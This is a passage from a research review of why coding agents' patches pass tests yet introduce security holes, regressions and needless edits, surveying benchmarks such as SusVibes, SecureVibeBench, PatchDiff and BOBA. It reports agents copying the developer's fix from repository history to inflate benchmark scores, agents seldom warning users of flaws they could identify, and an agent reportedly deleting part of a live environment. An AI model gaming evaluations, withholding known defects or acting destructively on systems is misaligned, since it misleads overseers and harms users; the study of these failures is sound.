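Coding agents read the issue and have some idea of what the code is for, so they don't search as blindly as GenProg. They still use test results to choose patches, as Wu and colleagues point out about two widely used systems, SWE-agent and Agentless. When an agent writes its own test, the test may reflect the same misreading of the issue as the patch. Ceka and colleagues counted patches that passed the agent's own test but failed the benchmark's. The share was 17–26% for SWE-agent and 4–5% for Agentless. These are ordinary failures,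 not collateral damage, but they show that choosing patches with a weak test can let wrong ones through.

Both systems ran on the same two language models, so the gap between them can't come from the models' training. Patch size also varied with the system. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, patches averaged 22 lines in Agentless and 474 in a system called OpenHands, while developers averaged 39 on the same tasks. OpenHands added about four new files per patch, which explains some of the extra length. These systems differ in several ways besides retrying, so the figures show that the workflow matters but not how much of the gap is due to selection.

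Retrying until the tests pass can raise the share of passing patches that are harmful. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. On an easy task, each attempt has an 80% chance of producing a sound patch that passes and a 5% chance of producing a harmful one that passes. On a hard task, the chances are 2% and 8%. If the agent makes one attempt per task, about 14% of its passing patches are harmful. If it retries until something passes, the figure rises to 43%, because every hard task now eventually yields a passing patch, and four in five of those are harmful.

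Stroebl and colleagues observed the same pattern in real models. The rate of wrong solutions that passed the tests rose with the number of attempts, because the easy tasks were soon solved and the hard ones remained. They also calculated that if a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit on attempts would be five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing were free.

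### Where the explanations overlap

Several of these explanations can be true of the same patch. A model may learn a bad habit from human code that RL then makes more common, which would fit what Shenfeld and colleagues found. A requirement missing from the issue is often missing from the tests too, so the agent may be neither asked to meet it nor rewarded for meeting it. Selection causes more harm with a weaker model, which needs more attempts and produces more wrong patches that pass. Selection can also enter training without RL. Stroebl and colleagues note that developers of reasoning models often build training data by keeping only the answers that pass a check.

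A model's ability to write the safe version does not show that the reward taught it to leave that version out, though people sometimes argue that it does. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a task in the web framework Django that required the program to convert a password to text before passing it on. The test used only passwords that were already text, and 25 wrong patches left out the conversion and passed. The agents probably knew how to do the conversion, since it is a single call to a standard function. But they may have copied a common human omission, read the issue as not requiring the conversion, or stopped at the first patch that passed. Copilot also failed to use an ability it had, as its database code showed, and a test-based reward is unlikely to be the reason.

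Experiments that change the reward can mislead in a similar way. Adding a security scan to the reward could reduce the number of security holes even if the test-only reward didn't create them, because the scan would also penalise flaws inherited from human code. As with defensive code, comparing the model before and after RL is a better test of the cause, provided the workflow stays the same.

The table below gives the predictions of each view on the assumption that it explains all of the damage.

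| View | Are agents worse than developers? | Does changing only the reward change the damage? | Does it fall with capability? | Does it fall when the model is told to avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-only reward | Yes, and worse than the same model before RL | Yes | Not reliably, and more RL may raise it | Partly, if the model keeps the skill |
| Weak models | Yes, especially where distant code matters | Little, unless training adds skill | Yes | Little |
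| Inherited habits | About the same | Only if the new reward penalises the flaw | Slowly, if at all | Yes, where the model knows a better way |
| Unstated requirements | No, if developers get the same text | Only if the new reward covers the requirement | Partly, as models guess intent better | Yes, strongly |
| Selection while working | Yes, and more so with more retries | Little, if the agent retries against the same tests | Yes, as agents need fewer retries | Little, unless the agent also checks for it |

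## Security holes in code that passes its tests

Security is a good first test of these views because researchers can run an attack and see whether it works. Two benchmarks published in 2026, SusVibes and SecureVibeBench, give agents ordinary programming tasks from real projects. Each runs the project's own tests on the agent's code, then checks it for a vulnerability that a developer once left in the same feature.

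### How SusVibes builds its tasks

"Vibe coding" means describing what a program should do and accepting an agent's code with little review. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from more than 20,000 commits (saved changes to a repository) that fixed vulnerabilities in open-source projects. They kept the Python fixes where the developers had also changed the tests.

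The version of a project just before such a fix contains the feature, working but vulnerable. A coding agent deletes the whole feature from that version. A second agent studies the deleted code and writes a request for the feature in the style of a GitHub issue, with instructions not to mention security. A third agent then compares the request with the developers' fixed code, line by line. If the fixed code does something that the request neither asks for nor implies, the process repeats with a larger deletion and a new request.

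The tests come in two sets. The functional tests are the ones the project had before the fix, and the security tests are the ones the developers added with it. Zhao and colleagues ran both sets on three versions of each project and kept a task only if the results followed this pattern:

| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | Fail | Fail |
| Vulnerable feature | Pass | Fail |
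| Fixed feature | Pass | Pass |

The middle row means that the project's ordinary tests can't detect the hole, so anyone who accepts code for passing them would have accepted the vulnerable version too.

The 186 tasks cover 79 types of weakness. The average project has 236,000 lines of code, and the average reference solution changes 175 lines. A task has about 67 functional tests and between three and four security tests.

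In the main experiments, every request ended with a reminder to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities, but it didn't specify which vulnerability to look for. The reminder makes it harder to attribute the results to unstated requirements. The third agent had also judged that the request implied everything in the secure version, but a language model's judgement on this is weaker evidence than a developer's would be.

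### A login check that answers too quickly

One task, taken from the web framework Django, is to write a function called verify_password, which compares the password a visitor types with the scrambled copy that the site stores. Some accounts have no usable password, for instance because their owners log in through another service. The function should reject every password for those accounts.

SWE-agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, wrote a function that works roughly like this:

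```python
def verify_password(password, stored):
    if password is None or not is_usable(stored):
        return False
    return slow_compare(password, stored)
```

This function returns the right answer for a correct password, a wrong one and an unusable one, so a functional test of all three would pass. But the comparison on the last line is slow by design, to hinder attackers who try millions of passwords, and the site responds faster when the function skips it. Django already does the slow work when a visitor enters a username that doesn't exist, so an attacker can infer from an unusually fast refusal that an account exists, and can collect valid usernames this way. The secure version does a slow calculation in every case and then returns the same answer.

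Here the functional tests miss the hole because they check only the answer, not how long it takes. In other tasks, as with "notes.txt", the tests include no hostile input. An agent working on the publishing system Wagtail wrote code that turns an editor's links into web page links and accepts any address. An attacker with an editor's account could store a small program as a link, and it would run in an administrator's browser with the administrator's powers. The fixed version accepts only known safe types of address. In a third example, Zhao and colleagues show that a function for copying repositories in the Git library GitPython passes the functional tests with or without a line that rejects dangerous options.

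A fourth case is harder to call a pure security flaw. The library aiohttp-session keeps website visitors logged in, and one of its settings limits how long a login lasts. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote code that stored the limit and read the time of each login but never compared the two, so old logins never expired. A user who had set the limit would call this a broken feature even if no attacker exploited it.

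### The scores

The best-performing pair in the published version was SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. It passed the functional tests on 57% of tasks, and both the functional and security tests on 11.8%. Of its about 106 working solutions, only 22 were secure, and the other 79.3% failed the security tests. Across all 12 pairings of agent and model that Zhao and colleagues tested, the agents solved an average of less than 10% of tasks both correctly and securely. More specific security hints did little to close the gap between working and secure code.

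An earlier version of the paper, from December 2025, used 200 tasks and gives slightly different figures for the same pair: 61.0% functional, 10.5% secure, and 82.8% of working solutions insecure. Five software engineers then checked whether the security tests would reject safe solutions that differed from the developers' own. They judged that 6.5% of the tests were tied to the original fix, and that another 44.0% checked the right property but might reject some safe alternatives. After they rewrote what they could, 186 tasks remained. Secure solutions went from 21 of 122 working solutions to 22 of 106, which is well within the expected variation between runs. Unfair tests therefore seem to explain little of the original result.

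Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools, reran the older 200 tasks with newer models in early 2026. *Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) reports the results for 13 pairings of agent and model. A security vendor gains from alarming figures, but Endor Labs first repeated four of the original experiments and got scores within six percentage points of the published ones. The rerun also found two faults in the benchmark.

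First, the security tests for 21 tasks required exact wording. The test for one task, from the template library Jinja, requires the error message "Spaces are not allowed". An agent wrote a broader check that blocked the attack but described the error differently, so it failed the test. Compagna left all 21 tasks out of the final scores.

The second fault made agents look much safer than they were. The repositories still contained their full history, including the developers' fix, and some agents looked it up. SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to solve 64.0% of tasks securely, but Compagna's review found that it had copied the fix in 163 of the 200 cases. Counting those as failures reduces the score to 1.5%. That score is too harsh a measure of ability, since the agent might have solved some of them without copying. In a later run with stricter instructions, Claude Code with the same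 model scored 8.4%. The revised benchmark removes the history.

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on the vendor's figures. It tests models from as late as August 2026 on the revised 186 tasks, using three agent programs, SWE-agent, Claude Code and OpenCode. It counts a task as passed even with up to a set number of test failures, so its scores may be slightly high. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

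| Source | Agent and model | Functional tests passed | Both sets passed | Working solutions that were insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Compagna | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 91% |
| Compagna | Codex, GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 17.3% | 72% |
| Le and colleagues | Average of three agents, GPT-5.4 | 68.8% | 20.3% | 71% |
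| Le and colleagues | Average of three agents, GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.5% | 19.0% | 70% |
| Le and colleagues | Average of three agents, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.9% | 20.8% | 75% |

Both sources cover GPT-5.4, and their results agree closely, which makes the vendor's measurements more credible than its summary of them. Compagna writes that nearly nine in ten solutions from Codex with GPT-5.4 are insecure, but this counts solutions that don't work. Of the solutions that worked, 72% were insecure.

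OpenCode with GPT-5.4 had the highest functional score, passing the functional tests on 93.0% of tasks and both the functional and security tests on 28.5%. Almost all of its code would look finished to a user who relied on functional tests, but about 69% of the solutions that passed them had the security hole. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, repeats later Endor Labs figures for Claude Fable 5 (59.8% functional, 19.0% secure) and for Cursor with GPT-5.5 (84.9% and 24.0%). Hyrax misdescribes the tasks as repairs of vulnerable code, so the figures need checking against the original. If they are correct, the insecure shares of functionally passing solutions are 68% and 72%, similar to the other results.

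### Agents in the developer's place

SusVibes starts from the code as it stood just before the fix. By then the vulnerability may have been in the project for years, and the surrounding code may have changed a great deal. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the commit in which the developer first introduced the flaw, to test whether an agent makes the same mistake as a person in the same situation.

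Projects rarely record which commit introduced a vulnerability, so it is difficult to find. Chen and colleagues started with 4,993 vulnerabilities in important C and C++ programs, each with an input known to trigger the flaw. A quick analysis of the projects' histories suggested possible origins for 1,632 of them. The researchers then ran the triggering input on the versions before and after each suspected commit. If only the later version failed, that commit had introduced the flaw. Only 254 vulnerabilities met this standard, and after further checks 105 tasks from 41 projects remained.

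The flaws all concern memory safety. C and C++ let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for a piece of data, and attackers can use such errors to crash the program or take it over. The agent gets the code from before the developer's change and a description of the change with no mention of security. Chen and colleagues count its patch as correct if the project's tests give the same results as for the developer's patch. They then check for the old flaw by running the input that triggers it, and for new flaws by using Semgrep, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns.

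The best pair, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct patches for 49 of 105 tasks (46.7%). Of those 49 patches, 24 either repeated the developer's flaw or set off a new warning, leaving 25 (23.8% of tasks) that were correct and had neither problem. OpenHands with the same model reached 19.0%. The models are from 2025 and therefore dated.

This insecure share of about half is lower than on SusVibes, even though it includes new warnings as well as the old flaw. But the languages, models and kinds of flaw differ, so the gap doesn't show that agents are safer in C. Within the benchmark, the risk also varied by type of flaw. The most common flaw, overrunning memory that the program requested while running, accounts for 46.7% of tasks, but agents repeated it in only about 10% of their attempts. They repeated a less common type of overrun in 33%.

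Chen and colleagues counted 292 suspicious new cases of 16 types. They reviewed 120 flagged pieces of code by hand and judged 11.4% truly vulnerable and 39.0% risky under certain conditions. The other 49.6% were false alarms. If that sample is typical, the 292 cases include about 33 real vulnerabilities. Semgrep can miss flaws, so the true number could be higher.

Chen and colleagues also roughly compared the agent with developers. In 4.9% of attempts, the agent's patch was correct and avoided the old flaw but set off a warning that the code before the change had not. When they compared the agent's patch with the developer's patch, the figure fell to 2.6%, because in the remaining cases the developer's code had set off the same warning. They conclude that developers introduce fewer security problems, but the numbers don't support this, because the comparison counts warnings that only the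 agent's patch set off and leaves out those that only the developer's patch set off. If the developer's patch alone set off a warning in 2.6% of attempts, the two would be equal.

### Why these benchmarks can't rank agents against people

Both benchmarks contain only tasks that the original developers had failed, so their results can't show whether agents write safer or less safe code than developers. In SusVibes, developers wrote the hole into 100% of the features, and SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote it into 79.3% of those it got working.

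Suppose developers complete 1,000 tasks that touch on security. In 100 of them the danger is well hidden, and developers miss it 90% of the time; in the other 900 it is obvious, and they miss it 1% of the time. They leave 90 + 9 = 99 holes, a rate of 9.9%. Researchers later collect those 99 tasks as a benchmark and give them to an agent exactly as careful as the developers. It misses the danger in 90% of the 90 hard tasks and 1% of the 9 easy ones, leaving 81 holes, a rate of 82%.

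The agent's score looks dreadful and is close to the real one on SusVibes, yet by construction this agent is no worse than the people. A second group of developers would also score 82%. In general, if the chance of a hole varies from task to task with mean μ and variance σ², and the agent has the same chance as a developer on every task, its expected rate on the benchmark is

μ + σ²/μ

The second term is the effect of choosing tasks by their outcome. It is zero only if every task is equally dangerous. In the example it adds 72 percentage points.

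The benchmark scores also don't measure how often an agent's working code is insecure in everyday use. SusVibes includes only features with a known danger that the ordinary tests missed. A typical change may involve no such danger, and a good test suite will catch some of the flaws that do occur. But the security tests check for only one past vulnerability per feature. A solution that passes them may have a different hole, so the measured insecure share on these tasks is more likely to be too low than too high.

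To compare agents and developers fairly, researchers would need to choose tasks before anyone knew how they would turn out. They could take a random sample of changes to code that handles passwords, files or input from strangers. They would give agents and developers the same request, repository and tests, and then attack every patch that passed, without knowing who had written it. The attacks would need to cover many types of weakness, since a developer might avoid one mistake and make another. The developers should be new to the project. The tasks should be newer than the models' training data, because an agent might otherwise remember the fix.

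Such a study would need a large sample. If developers leave a security hole in 10% of working patches and agents in 15%, researchers would need about 680 working patches from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That may be why they prefer tasks with known flaws, where every attempt is informative.

A cheaper option is to ask new developers to redo the SusVibes tasks. This comparison would favor the agents, because a developer got each task wrong, so the tasks may be harder for people than for agents. If the agents still did worse, that would be strong evidence that they are less careful than people. If they did better, the result would mean little, because the choice of tasks could explain it.

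### The same task beside safe and unsafe code

Researchers can learn something about causes without involving developers by giving one agent the same task under two conditions. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) did this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* with several of the strongest models of late 2026. They removed a piece of code from a real C or C++ project and asked the agent to write it again. They set this task in two copies of the project, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety check.

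They built 20 such pairs and ran each agent five times on every task. A result counted as secure if the project compiled and survived the input that had triggered the original flaw. All five models did worse beside unsafe code, by 35.4 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91.0% secure to 42.0%, and the smallest drop was 25.0 points. Compiling is a much weaker standard than passing tests, so some of the code counted here may not have worked properly.

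A second experiment used proper functional tests. Three of the models wrote 96 small web applications in folders next to other finished applications, which they did not need for the task. Compared with having no neighbours, insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure applications by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. The effect is smaller than in the first experiment, probably because an agent can ignore a neighbouring application but has to read the surrounding code to fill a gap in an existing project.

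The training reward can't explain the difference between the two conditions, since the same trained model wrote the code in both. Pearce and colleagues had already found the same tendency in the first version of Copilot. Copying from the surrounding code therefore accounts for some of the holes in agents' code, and perhaps for some of the failures on SusVibes, where the old version of the project may still contain other flaws. Its effect in practice depends on how often real projects contain similar unsafe code, which Sun and colleagues didn't measure.

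The researchers also examined whether the agents knew their code was flawed. After an agent wrote the flaw, they asked it to review its work for bugs. In a separate copy of the conversation, they asked why it had written the code that way. Across three models, 69.9% of the reviews identified the specific flaw, and 76.5% of the explanations cited similar code elsewhere in the project. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but here it agrees with the experiment.

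Lack of knowledge is therefore a poor explanation for most of these flaws. The agents rarely mentioned the problem unless asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of the cases where it had written the flaw, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three models never did. A short review would have caught many of the holes, but a reward that depends only on tests gives an agent no credit for doing one. The reward may have caused this neglect, but these results don't show that it did, because an agent that had never learned to review its work would behave the same way.

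## Behaviour that breaks where no test looks

To find broken behaviour other than security holes, researchers need a standard for what the program should do. Differential testing uses the developer's patch as that standard. Researchers apply the agent's patch to one copy of the project and the developer's patch to another, run both copies on the same new inputs and compare the results.

Suppose the developer fixed the "notes.txt" bug by ignoring dots, while the agent deleted the whole check. Both patches pass the task tests, but they can behave differently on new inputs.

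| Name requested | Developer's patch | Agent's patch | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| notes.txt | Opens the file | Opens the file | No difference |
| ../config/passwords | Raises an error | Opens the password file | Damage |
| my-notes.txt | Raises an error | Opens the file | Unclear |

The hyphen case is unclear because the complaint mentioned only a dot, and the maintainers might accept hyphens too. Wu and colleagues note that a difference is the strongest evidence when the program is meant to accept the input and the requirement determines the right answer.

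### Passing patches that differ from the developer's

For *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) collected 877 patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The patches came from three agents, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, which solved 53.0–62.2% of the tasks, well below today's best scores.

The researchers began by running every test file in each project, including those the benchmark leaves out. They found 68 patches (7.8%) that failed a test the developer's patch passed. Wang and colleagues call all 68 regressions, but their own example looks more like a failure to deliver the requested feature than damage to something else. In that Django task, the agent had to restore an old format for encoding session data, and its encoder appears to be incompatible with the project's existing decoder for that format.

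They then used their own tool, PatchDiff, to look for differences that no existing test covers. It gives a language model both patches and a function they affect, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It runs each new test 20 times on both versions to exclude unstable results. PatchDiff found differences in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and the projects' own tests would have missed 215 of those.

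A difference may not be an error, so the researchers checked 77 of the 260 by hand. The last column below groups their verdicts by whether the requested change works and the harm lies elsewhere.

| Verdict | Patches | Collateral damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Broke behaviour unrelated to the issue | 11 | Yes |
| Fixed the issue but added a harmful, irrelevant change | 3 | Yes |
| Fixed the issue for only some inputs | 6 | No, the task is unfinished |
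| Contained a plain coding error | 2 | Unclear |
| Correct | 4 | No |
| Uncertain | 51 | Unknown |

One of the 11 closely resembles the deleted file-name check. The algebra library SymPy wrongly raised an "imaginary coordinates" error when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The developer corrected the faulty check. CodeStory's patch instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy accepted ordinary points again but also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it should reject.

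The uncertain patches differ from the developer's in ways the issue doesn't cover. In the plotting library Matplotlib, saving a figure to a file caused a crash. CodeStory's patch stops the crash but leaves a reloaded figure without its canvas, the object it is drawn on. The developer's patch keeps the canvas available. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether CodeStory's patch was wrong, because the issue only called for stopping the crash.

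The estimate depends largely on how one counts these 51 uncertain patches. Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong, but that includes unfinished fixes. For collateral damage alone, the 14 clear cases in the sample scale up to about 47 of the 260. Another 23 patches failed the projects' own tests, although PatchDiff detected no difference. If all 23 count as collateral damage, the total is about 70 of 877, or 8%. If every uncertain patch were also harmful, it would be 28%.

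The true figure is probably much nearer to 8%, because a second developer working from the same issue would also differ from the first in unspecified details. Nobody ran that comparison, so the study has no developer baseline. The method can't supply one by itself because it treats the developer's patch as correct, though developers leave bugs too. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) pairs tasks with a later pull request that repaired a defect, and runs the later tests on agents' patches for the original task. An agent's patch that avoided the defect would differ from the developer's original patch and look suspicious in a differential test. However, PatchDiff must also miss some real damage, because it examines at most ten functions per patch and relies on a small, old model (GPT-4o mini).

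In 21 of the 77 patches, the difference came from a change that only the agent made, and in just 4 it came from a change that only the developer made. Thirteen of the 21 explicitly handled extra situations, such as special inputs. This is consistent with the insurance argument, that agents add code in case a hidden test needs it, but a habit of defensive programming learned from human code would produce the same pattern.

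### Errors in the grading

Some harmful or unfinished patches pass because the grading script misreads the test results. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that SWE-bench's script mishandled tests whose log entries ran over two lines. In one Django task, it treated the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Correcting the script changed the recorded tests for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and showed that 79 patches had been wrongly counted as solving their tasks.

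Weak tests were a separate problem. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write additional tests for each issue, compared the agents' patches with the developers', and reviewed the discrepancies by hand. They found 26 Verified tasks with insufficient tests. Of the 584 passing patches for those tasks, 92 (15.7%) failed the new tests. That percentage covers only tasks with known gaps, so it is a poor guide to passing patches in general. The corrected script had already exposed two of the 92, so the two checks together exposed 169 patches. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks, the corrected script exposed 64 patches and the new tests 170, or 176 after accounting for overlap.

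Many of these are probably unfinished fixes. For example, one issue in the charting library Seaborn asked for a curve-fitting function to cope with missing data. The original test had gaps in both the x and y values, but an agent's patch failed when only x had a gap, so the requested feature itself didn't fully work. Yu and colleagues aimed their new tests at the issues being fixed, which made the tests more likely to find unfinished fixes than damage elsewhere, and they didn't count the two separately.

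Tests can also reject sound patches. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automated review with a final human check judged 27.4% of its 731 public tasks broken, and a panel of software engineers put the figure at 34.1%. As in SWE-bench Verified, some tests require details that the task never mentions, because they were written to check one particular change. Other tasks leave out requirements or mislead the agent.

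The automated review found that tests lenient enough to pass incomplete fixes were the main fault in only 4.1% of tasks, and the engineers put the figure at 9.4%. Most of the broken tasks therefore had some other flaw. However, like the audit of SWE-bench Verified, this one identified suspicious tasks partly by looking at where models failed, so it may have missed some lenient tests. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark. Overly strict tests inflate counts of collateral damage in the same way as uncertain differences, because legitimate choices get counted as faults.

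### How often agents break existing tests

A careful grader rejects patches that fail regression tests, but these failures still show how often agents break existing behaviour. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, ran a compressed version of the open model Qwen3-Coder 30B on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It produced 86 patches, which broke 562 of 9,245 regression tests (6.08%). Twenty-six of the patches (30.2%) broke at least one.

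The 6.08% figure depends heavily on two patches to the astronomy library Astropy, which failed all of their regression tests (322 and 80) and account for 72% of the failures. When Alonso and colleagues gave the agent a list of the tests related to each file, failures dropped to 155, but almost all of that improvement came from the same two tasks. In one, failures fell from 322 to 12, and in the other the agent submitted nothing. The number of patches with a regression barely changed, from 26 of 86 to 25 of 74.

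Alonso and colleagues report that no patch both solved its task and broke a regression test, and they infer that correct fixes and regressions are largely separate. This finding would be informative under their paper's definition of a solved task, which requires only that the fail-to-pass tests pass. But they graded the patches with the standard SWE-bench program, which counts a task as solved only if the regression tests pass too. If they took the number of solved tasks from that program, the overlap had to be zero. This seems the likelier explanation. Thirty-one tasks were solved, and if solving a task and breaking a test were unrelated, about nine patches would have done both. Correct patches surely break fewer regression tests than incorrect ones, but it would be surprising if no correct patch broke one in any of the three setups.

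Other experiments do find an overlap. *ANTE* (2026) describes a Django patch that passed every test of the requested change but broke authentication for sites with custom user models. The agent tried to run the authentication tests, but they failed to start, first because of a missing module and then because of the test settings. So the agent relied on its own script and submitted the patch. Fourteen other attempts in the same run ended the same way. The case fits both the weakness and the effort explanations, because a more capable agent might have got the tests running and a more persistent one might have kept trying.

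Newer models also break existing tests. In *TensorBench* (2026), whose tasks involve a numerical computing framework, 16.1% of Claude 4.7's patches broke at least one existing test, compared with 23.6% for Codex 5.5 and 36.7% for the older Codex 5.4.

### Damage over a series of requests

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on 2026 models. It tests ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 chains of 20 requests drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code its earlier work left, and never learns whether it succeeded. Hidden tests check the new behaviour and everything built before it. The patches written by the projects' developers pass all of these tests at every step, so it is possible to complete a chain without breaking anything.

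Depending on the model, 23–43% of attempts at a chain broke a previously passing test at some point. The rate per request is much lower. In 1,153 of 55,545 requests (2.1%), the model passed all the request's own tests but broke something that had worked. In another 3,384, it failed only the request's own tests, which is ordinary failure, and in 250 it failed those tests and also broke something that had worked. At a 2.1% rate, the chance of at least one break that the request's own tests miss is about one in three over 20 requests.

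This is far below the 30.2% of patches with a regression in *TDAD*, because the models are much stronger, many of the projects are small, and the requests are detailed, at about 600 words each. A typical bug report gives an agent less information.

The agents mostly broke their own earlier work. A language model sorted the failures by cause, and in 1,111 of the 1,251 regressions where an older test failed, that test belonged to an earlier request in the same chain. In one case, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators (wrappers that modify a function) so that users could combine them. It searched the project's history for behaviour it needed to preserve, saw that the decorators were new, and wrongly concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It then redesigned them, which broke two tests from a request it had completed earlier.

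Running tests gave the agents little protection. They ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. Cuadron and Gupta explain that agents test what they wrote, which may not be what the user asked for.

Some of the failures are probably unfair. A second model re-examined 1,733 doubtful cases and attributed 795 of them, about 17% of all failures, to tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. The two models' labels are only a rough guide, since in an earlier check such judges chose the same cause just 55% of the time.

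### Crashes that disappear along with the feature

Security repairs make it easier to decide whether a difference is an error, because a fix for a crash should leave the program working properly on harmless inputs. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 213 flawed C and C++ programs, each with an input that triggers a crash. They chose flaws whose cause lies away from where the program crashes.

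The three best agents stopped the supplied crash in 97–98% of tasks, but only 57–59% of their patches also survived related attacks and preserved the program's behaviour. Shen and colleagues checked behaviour by running the projects' unit tests and comparing the patched program's output on harmless inputs with that of a version they had repaired and checked by hand. Without the output comparison, the agents' scores would have been 8.1 percentage points higher on average.

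The researchers reviewed all 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and found every one faulty, whereas 51 of PatchDiff's 77 cases were uncertain. But 15 of the 18 missed the cause of the flaw and changed code further along, so they were failed repairs even if they also altered the output. The other three rejected valid inputs.

Another agent, Buttercup, produced a clearer case of collateral damage. It stopped a crash in nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, by deleting the entire block that extracts information about encrypted connections. Many of GenProg's patches also removed a feature along with the bug.

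### Failures outside benchmarks

Incidents at companies are harder to classify. Tech Brew's *a vibe check for ai coding* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Amazon's agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services by deleting and recreating part of its environment. Amazon disputes this and blames people. Even if the report is right, the agent made its mistake while acting on a running system, and nothing in the account suggests that a patch that had passed its tests was involved.

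Rousseau (2026) gives a smaller but closer example in *Stop trying to review AI's code faster*. An agent helped the software company Rootly move its feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a product on and off, to a new provider. The code was correct and the tests passed, but the agent also flipped the wrong flag in the wrong system, and a feature stayed broken for hours before anyone noticed. Rousseau calls it a near miss because it happened in staging, a pre-release copy of the product. The account is first-hand, though Rousseau uses it on a company blog to argue for making changes easier to undo. Because the mistake was in a setting outside the patch, more thorough tests of the code would not have caught it, and a reward based on those tests would not have penalised it.

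## Edits the task did not need

An agent can also do harm by changing code it had no reason to touch. Counting these edits requires knowing how small the patch could have been, which nobody knows in a real project. The developer's patch is only one of many that would work, and it may also contain unnecessary edits. Some researchers therefore plant bugs whose smallest fix they know. Others undo a finished patch piece by piece to see which pieces are needed to pass the tests.

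### Bugs with a known smallest fix

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) started with 400 short, working Python functions and damaged each slightly, for example by changing "<" to "<=" or making a loop run one step too far. They kept a damaged function only if it failed its tests. The smallest fix is to reverse the damage, which changes a single token (here a whole word, number or symbol of code) in about half of the functions and never touches more than two lines.

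To measure a repair, they use edit distance, the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one piece of code into another. Dividing this by the length of the longer piece gives d, which lies between 0 and 1. If C is the damaged function, G the correct one and M the model's repair, the excess is

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

The second term is the size of the smallest fix, so E is zero when the model's edit is no larger than that. Suppose a function has 100 tokens and the smallest fix replaces one of them, a distance of 0.01. If a model makes this fix and also adds 50 tokens, its edit has a distance of 51/150, or 0.34, and E is 0.33. The averages include only repairs that pass the tests.

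Zhu and colleagues gave 20 models a function in which correcting one off-by-one line was enough to pass all five tests. Each model tried five times. GPT-5.4 passed them after deleting five lines and adding 60. The new lines validated the input, converted its number type, masked missing values and recomputed a curve at new points. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the task did not require a long answer.

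Over all 400 functions, the excess averaged 0.195. It ranged from 0.060 for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on to 0.438 for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting. Opus 4.6 passed on 91.2% of the functions and GPT-5 on 71.3%, so large edits weren't necessary for a high pass rate. This is some evidence against the insurance argument, which is that agents add code because it helps them pass tests they can't see. It doesn't refute the argument, because the two models differ in too many other ways.

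A large excess usually means unnecessary changes. A reviewer examined 100 passing repairs with a large excess, without knowing which model had written each one. The reviewer found needless edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes and could not decide on four.

### What the models added

Across five models, 530 passing repairs had an excess of at least 0.5. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label all of them to see what these large repairs contained. A repair could receive several labels.

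| Kind of extra edit | Share of repairs |
|---|---|
| Defensive checks and fallbacks | 64.2% |
| Rewritten data flow, which solves the task afresh instead of patching it | 63.2% |
| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% |
| Added features, such as plots and reports | 23.6% |
| Backup resources or built-in data | 3.2% |

Unneeded edits are most likely to do harm when they change a function's output. One damaged function recorded a computer's processor use in a file, one measurement per line. GPT-5.5 fixed the bugs, but it also changed the function to hold all the measurements in memory and write them as a single JSON list. This is clearly collateral damage, because the tests passed but a program that read the file line by line would now fail.

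A second round of labelling covered all 8,195 passing repairs by the five models, including the small ones.

| Excess | Repairs | Share with changed outputs or side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 2,644 | 1.6% |
| Up to 0.1 | 1,432 | 17.9% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 2,083 | 29.3% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 1,506 | 32.9% |
| 0.5 or more | 530 | 36.4% |

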